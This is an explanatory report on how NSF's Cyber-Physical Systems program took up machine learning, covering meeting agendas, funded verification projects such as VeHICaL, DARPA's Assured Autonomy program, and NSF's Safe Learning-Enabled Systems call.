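Researchers in control theory, formal methods, robotics, and machine learning all brought work on learning into the Cyber-Physical Systems program. Some had been in the program for years before they began working on machine learning. NSF largely followed researchers in choosing machine learning as a subject, but its rules influenced which questions they pursued.

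### Learning at the program's meetings

NSF regularly holds meetings for the principal investigators (PIs) who lead the projects it funds. The agendas give a rough picture of what interested the field, though NSF staff help organize the meetings.

Connected communities and the Internet of Things took up much of the program at NSF's *Seventh Annual Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting* (2016), which opened with a keynote about a network of sensors around Chicago. Only two of the 27 research talks with listed titles mentioned learning. One introduced VeHICaL, a Berkeley-led project on semi-autonomous vehicles, and the other was about using deep learning to calibrate machines for 3D printing.

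Learning was no more prominent in November 2018, six months after researchers submitted proposals under the first call to mention machine learning. The agenda in CPS-VO's *2018 Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting* (2018) lists seven mini-workshops on subjects such as farming, edge computing and security, and none has "learning" in its title.

Interest may have been greater than the titles suggest, because the agenda does not give the subjects of the researchers' 90-second talks. Two of the workshop leaders, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Soumik Sarkar, also appear in a later CPS-VO list of posters, each with a grant on learning. Both grant numbers begin with 18. NSF award numbers normally start with the fiscal year of the application, so both had probably applied before the meeting.

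A year later, at the 2019 meeting, learning had its own session, a mini-workshop called "Learning for Control" that Zavlanos and Pappas (2020) summarized in a paper of the same name. The meeting also included a poster, archived by CPS-VO, on a "self-learning" controller for networked systems. In the call for 2020, NSF then made machine learning a core research area, "including real-time learning for control". The wording resembles the workshop's title, but this is only weak evidence that NSF was listening to its researchers, since the phrase was not unusual and NSF staff may have encouraged the workshop.

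The later poster list comes from a meeting in about 2024. Among its first 144 entries, 26 have "learning" in the title, and another eight refer to artificial intelligence, neural networks or deep perception. Together they make up about 24% of those entries, compared with 7% of the talks in 2016. The comparison is rough because the organizers chose the 2016 talks from a much larger set of projects, and because the later list includes some work that other NSF programs paid for.

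### What each community contributed

Control theorists, who study how feedback keeps a system steady, could show how wrong a learned model can be before the feedback stops working. For example, suppose a drone's distance from its planned path grows by a factor a at each step unless the controller corrects it. Engineers compute an estimate of a, written â, from flight data and apply a correction of −â times the current distance. The next distance is then (a − â) times the current one, so the drone returns to its path if the estimate is off by less than 1. If the error is at most 0.3, each step removes at least 70% of the distance.

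Real systems have many interacting variables, and a controller that keeps learning changes while it is flying. The poster list includes a project on this kind of adaptive control by Michael Lemmon of Notre Dame. It uses meta-learning, in which a program learns from earlier tasks how to learn a new one faster.

Formal-methods researchers brought techniques for proving properties of neural networks. One simple technique follows a range of inputs through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every neuron gives a guaranteed range for the final output.

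The range is often too wide to be useful. Suppose two values are always equal and each lies between 0 and 1. If a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0, but a method that uses only the bounds gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers, and more precise methods need more computing. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook has a grant to verify AI in cyber-physical systems through "input quantization". Quantization means rounding values to a fixed set, which can leave a verifier with a finite number of cases to check.

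Robotics and machine learning researchers brought tasks that are hard to describe with equations. Joseph Davidson's project at Oregon State involves a robot that learns to pick fruit using sensors in its hand. Luca Carlone of MIT works on "certifiable perception", which overlaps with formal methods. Eric Mazumdar of Caltech studies learning in settings where many parties act strategically, such as drivers choosing routes through a city.

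Many of these people already worked in the field. George Pappas spoke about its foundations at the 2016 meeting, three years before the learning workshop. Paulo Tabuada of UCLA also spoke in 2016, about student competitions, and later had a grant for "formally correct deep perception". Some of the growth in learning projects came from established researchers changing what they worked on, so the evidence for an influx from outside is weaker than the number of projects suggests.

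### Three funded projects

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) is the clearest case of the program funding work on learning before its calls mentioned the topic. The award was worth $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm (2016), a research group that included two of the project's leaders. It began in September 2016, but the award number starts with 15, so the team probably applied in fiscal 2015. That year's call listed neither autonomy nor machine learning among its research topics.

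*VeHICaL* (Seshia, 2018) aimed to design a vehicle's controller and its human interface together, with provable guarantees about the whole system. Proving an automatic driver safe is not enough if it hands control to a person looking at a phone, so the team wanted requirements for when and how control should change hands. The team included specialists in formal methods, control and cognitive science, and planned to test its methods on human-operated cars and drones with some automation.

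One of the project's papers was about "compositional falsification" of systems with machine learning components. Falsification means searching for a case where the system fails, and a compositional search examines the parts separately. For a braking car, engineers might first use the equations of motion to find the speeds and distances at which a misread image would cause a crash. They could then test the neural network only on images from those situations. This takes far fewer tests than trying every image at every speed, but finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

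The project's results included two open-source tools: Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, and VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain AI. Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in *VeHICaL* that they had demonstrated both on industrial case studies and connected them to commercial simulators. By then the award period ran to August 2023, two years longer than first planned.

A project that began in July 2019, after NSF had started asking about learning, studied how to combine guarantees from different components. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2021) defines a contract as sets of variables, assumptions and guarantees. If the assumptions hold, the component must deliver the guarantees. Nuzzo extended contracts to components that behave unpredictably, so that the guarantees can involve probabilities.

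The braking car shows how this works, with invented numbers. The camera's contract assumes at least 50 metres of visibility and guarantees that the distance estimate is accurate enough in 99.9% of stops. The brake's contract assumes an accurate estimate and guarantees that the car stops in time in 99.95% of stops. When visibility is at least 50 metres, the car therefore fails to stop in time in at most 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15% of stops, whether or not the failures are related. If the engineers replace the camera's neural network, they need to recheck only the camera's contract.

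The website FindGrants lists an NSF award (number 2514748) of up to $214,000 that runs until October 2026. The award has the same project description as Nuzzo's original grant, so it probably continues that project.

Ivan Ruchkin's project at the University of Florida began in June 2025. NSF is paying $600,000 over five years through CAREER, its grant for early-career faculty, according to the University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025). The project addresses the problem that engineers often cannot state what a learned component assumes about the world. For example, a network trained on daytime images may depend on daylight without anyone having written that down.

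In *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin planned three stages of work: finding the assumptions and expressing them formally, checking them before and during operation, and helping the system recover when one fails. The test platforms include small racing cars and underwater vehicles. This work complements contracts, because a guarantee is of little use if nobody knows its assumptions.

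### DARPA asked first

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, had already raised the question that NSF put in its 2018 call. On August 16, 2017, about eight months before NSF began accepting proposals under that call, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a program for "cyber-physical systems that learn". DARPA objected that existing ways of showing safety assumed a system would stop learning once it was in use.

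In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for potential applicants, the program manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), contrasted a brake that a driver controls electronically with one that uses a camera and a neural network to avoid collisions. Engineers could assure the safety of the first but not the second. Neema also cited an estimate that traditional testing of autonomous vehicles could require 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

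DARPA wanted "continual assurance", meaning evidence that engineers provide at design time and then keep monitoring and updating during operation. It planned four areas of work:

- Design: tools to model and verify systems with learned components.
- Monitoring: methods for learning safely, and monitors that enforce safety limits or detect when conditions no longer match the training data.
- Dynamic assurance: a structured safety argument that the system re-evaluates as new evidence comes in.
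- Integration: vehicles and simulators on which to try the tools.

Neema gave illustrative numerical targets. Existing methods could handle systems with about ten variables and no learned components. By the end, DARPA hoped to handle 100 variables and four to six learned components. It also wanted monitoring to use less than 10% of the system's computing resources, and to cut physical trials to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000. These goals show what DARPA considered difficult in 2017, not what researchers achieved.

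Researchers in NSF's program could easily hear about this, because CPS-VO carried the notice for DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Proposers Day*. The timing and the close match in subject make it hard to argue that NSF's 2018 questions opened the field, but they do not prove that NSF copied DARPA. Both agencies could have been responding to the same researchers, and NSF had funded VeHICaL a year before DARPA's announcement.

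### How NSF influenced the work

In 2018, NSF described ideas from AI and machine learning as "challenging" the field, which suggests that the change was already happening. But NSF could still influence what researchers did with those ideas. Its rules that year required applicants to contribute to a core research area and explain how their results would carry over to other applications, so a more accurate neural network for a single task was not enough.

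NSF was still applying this kind of filter in 2025. In *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter advised applicants to convince reviewers that their research was "not just a design of a new AI model". They listed this among common concerns, so reviewers had presumably seen many such proposals. By then, NSF hardly needed to attract machine learning to the program, and its more important role was to keep the research connected to physical systems.

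Learning projects became much more common after NSF made machine learning a core area in 2020. This is consistent with the call having led, but the number would probably have risen without the new wording, because machine learning was spreading through engineering generally at the time. A better test would compare the change in applications with the change at a similar program that kept its wording. This would be difficult for outsiders because NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects.

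NSF and the research community also shared some people. Jonathan Sprinkle spoke at the 2016 meeting as a researcher from Arizona and was an NSF program director by the time of the 2018 call. Abhishek Dubey and Oleg Sokolsky, who gave the 2025 advice for NSF, were both on project teams in the 2016 agenda. Researchers who move into the agency can bring the field's interests into the calls and then influence the field through those calls.

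### A separate program for safe learning

NSF took a clearer lead with its call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (February 2023), for a program it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

The call was much stricter about safety than any cyber-physical systems call. Applicants had to state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and list the conditions under which it would be safe. They also had to provide a way to measure how far the system met the standard and a plan for validating it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of the required sections.

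NSF also conceded that proving a learned component safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It suggested testing systems on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions, monitoring them in use, and sometimes examining the internal logic of a learned model. This partly answered NSF's 2018 question about what high confidence means for systems that learn. Researchers could offer rigorous statistical evidence where a complete proof was infeasible.

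| | Cyber-Physical Systems, 2018 call | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system | Required | Not required |
| Learned component | Optional | Required |
| Safety | One of 13 core areas | Required in every project |
| Defence against attackers | Included under security | Out of scope |
| Largest award | $7 million | $1.5 million |

In October 2023, NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, for 11 projects. Several would have fitted easily into Cyber-Physical Systems, including work on power grids, self-driving cars and home robots. One team, from Illinois and South Carolina, proposed a "Data-enabled Simplex", which would adapt the established Simplex design to systems that learn. Simplex pairs a complicated controller with a simple, proven backup. Other projects, such as one at Harvard on the safety of generative AI, had no obvious physical part.

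The two programs shared people as well as subjects. David Corman was a contact for both. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Pappas and Nikolai Matni won one of the first SLES awards. Matni also appears in the CPS-VO poster list with a Cyber-Physical Systems grant on robust learning. The new program gave researchers like these another source of funding, but it also let in machine learning researchers who had no interest in physical systems.

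The last deadline was January 16, 2024, and NSF has since archived the program. Some projects are still running. FindGrants lists one, funded by NSF and Open Philanthropy, that continues until July 2027 and tests its methods on small autonomous racing cars.

### What the budgets can show

If NSF was trying to lead the field toward machine learning, it did so without increasing the planned budget for its Cyber-Physical Systems calls. It planned to spend $34 million in 2015 and $29.5 million in 2018, when it first asked about machine learning. The figure jumped in 2019, then fell to $17 million in 2020, when machine learning became a core area and NSF excluded small projects.

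The figures cover every topic, though, so the share for machine learning could have grown while the total stayed flat. Dubey and colleagues report that the NSF program made 1,424 awards worth about $856 million from 2009 to 2025, but they also did not break the total down by topic. The average award was about $601,000.

The number of awards is also larger than the number of projects, because NSF often gives each university in a team its own award. VeHICaL had three award numbers. CPS-VO's archive from September 2023 ranked Seshia's project page among 804 projects, which suggests how large the difference is. Anyone counting machine learning awards would have to combine these duplicates, then decide whether a project like VeHICaL belongs under learning, verification or human factors.
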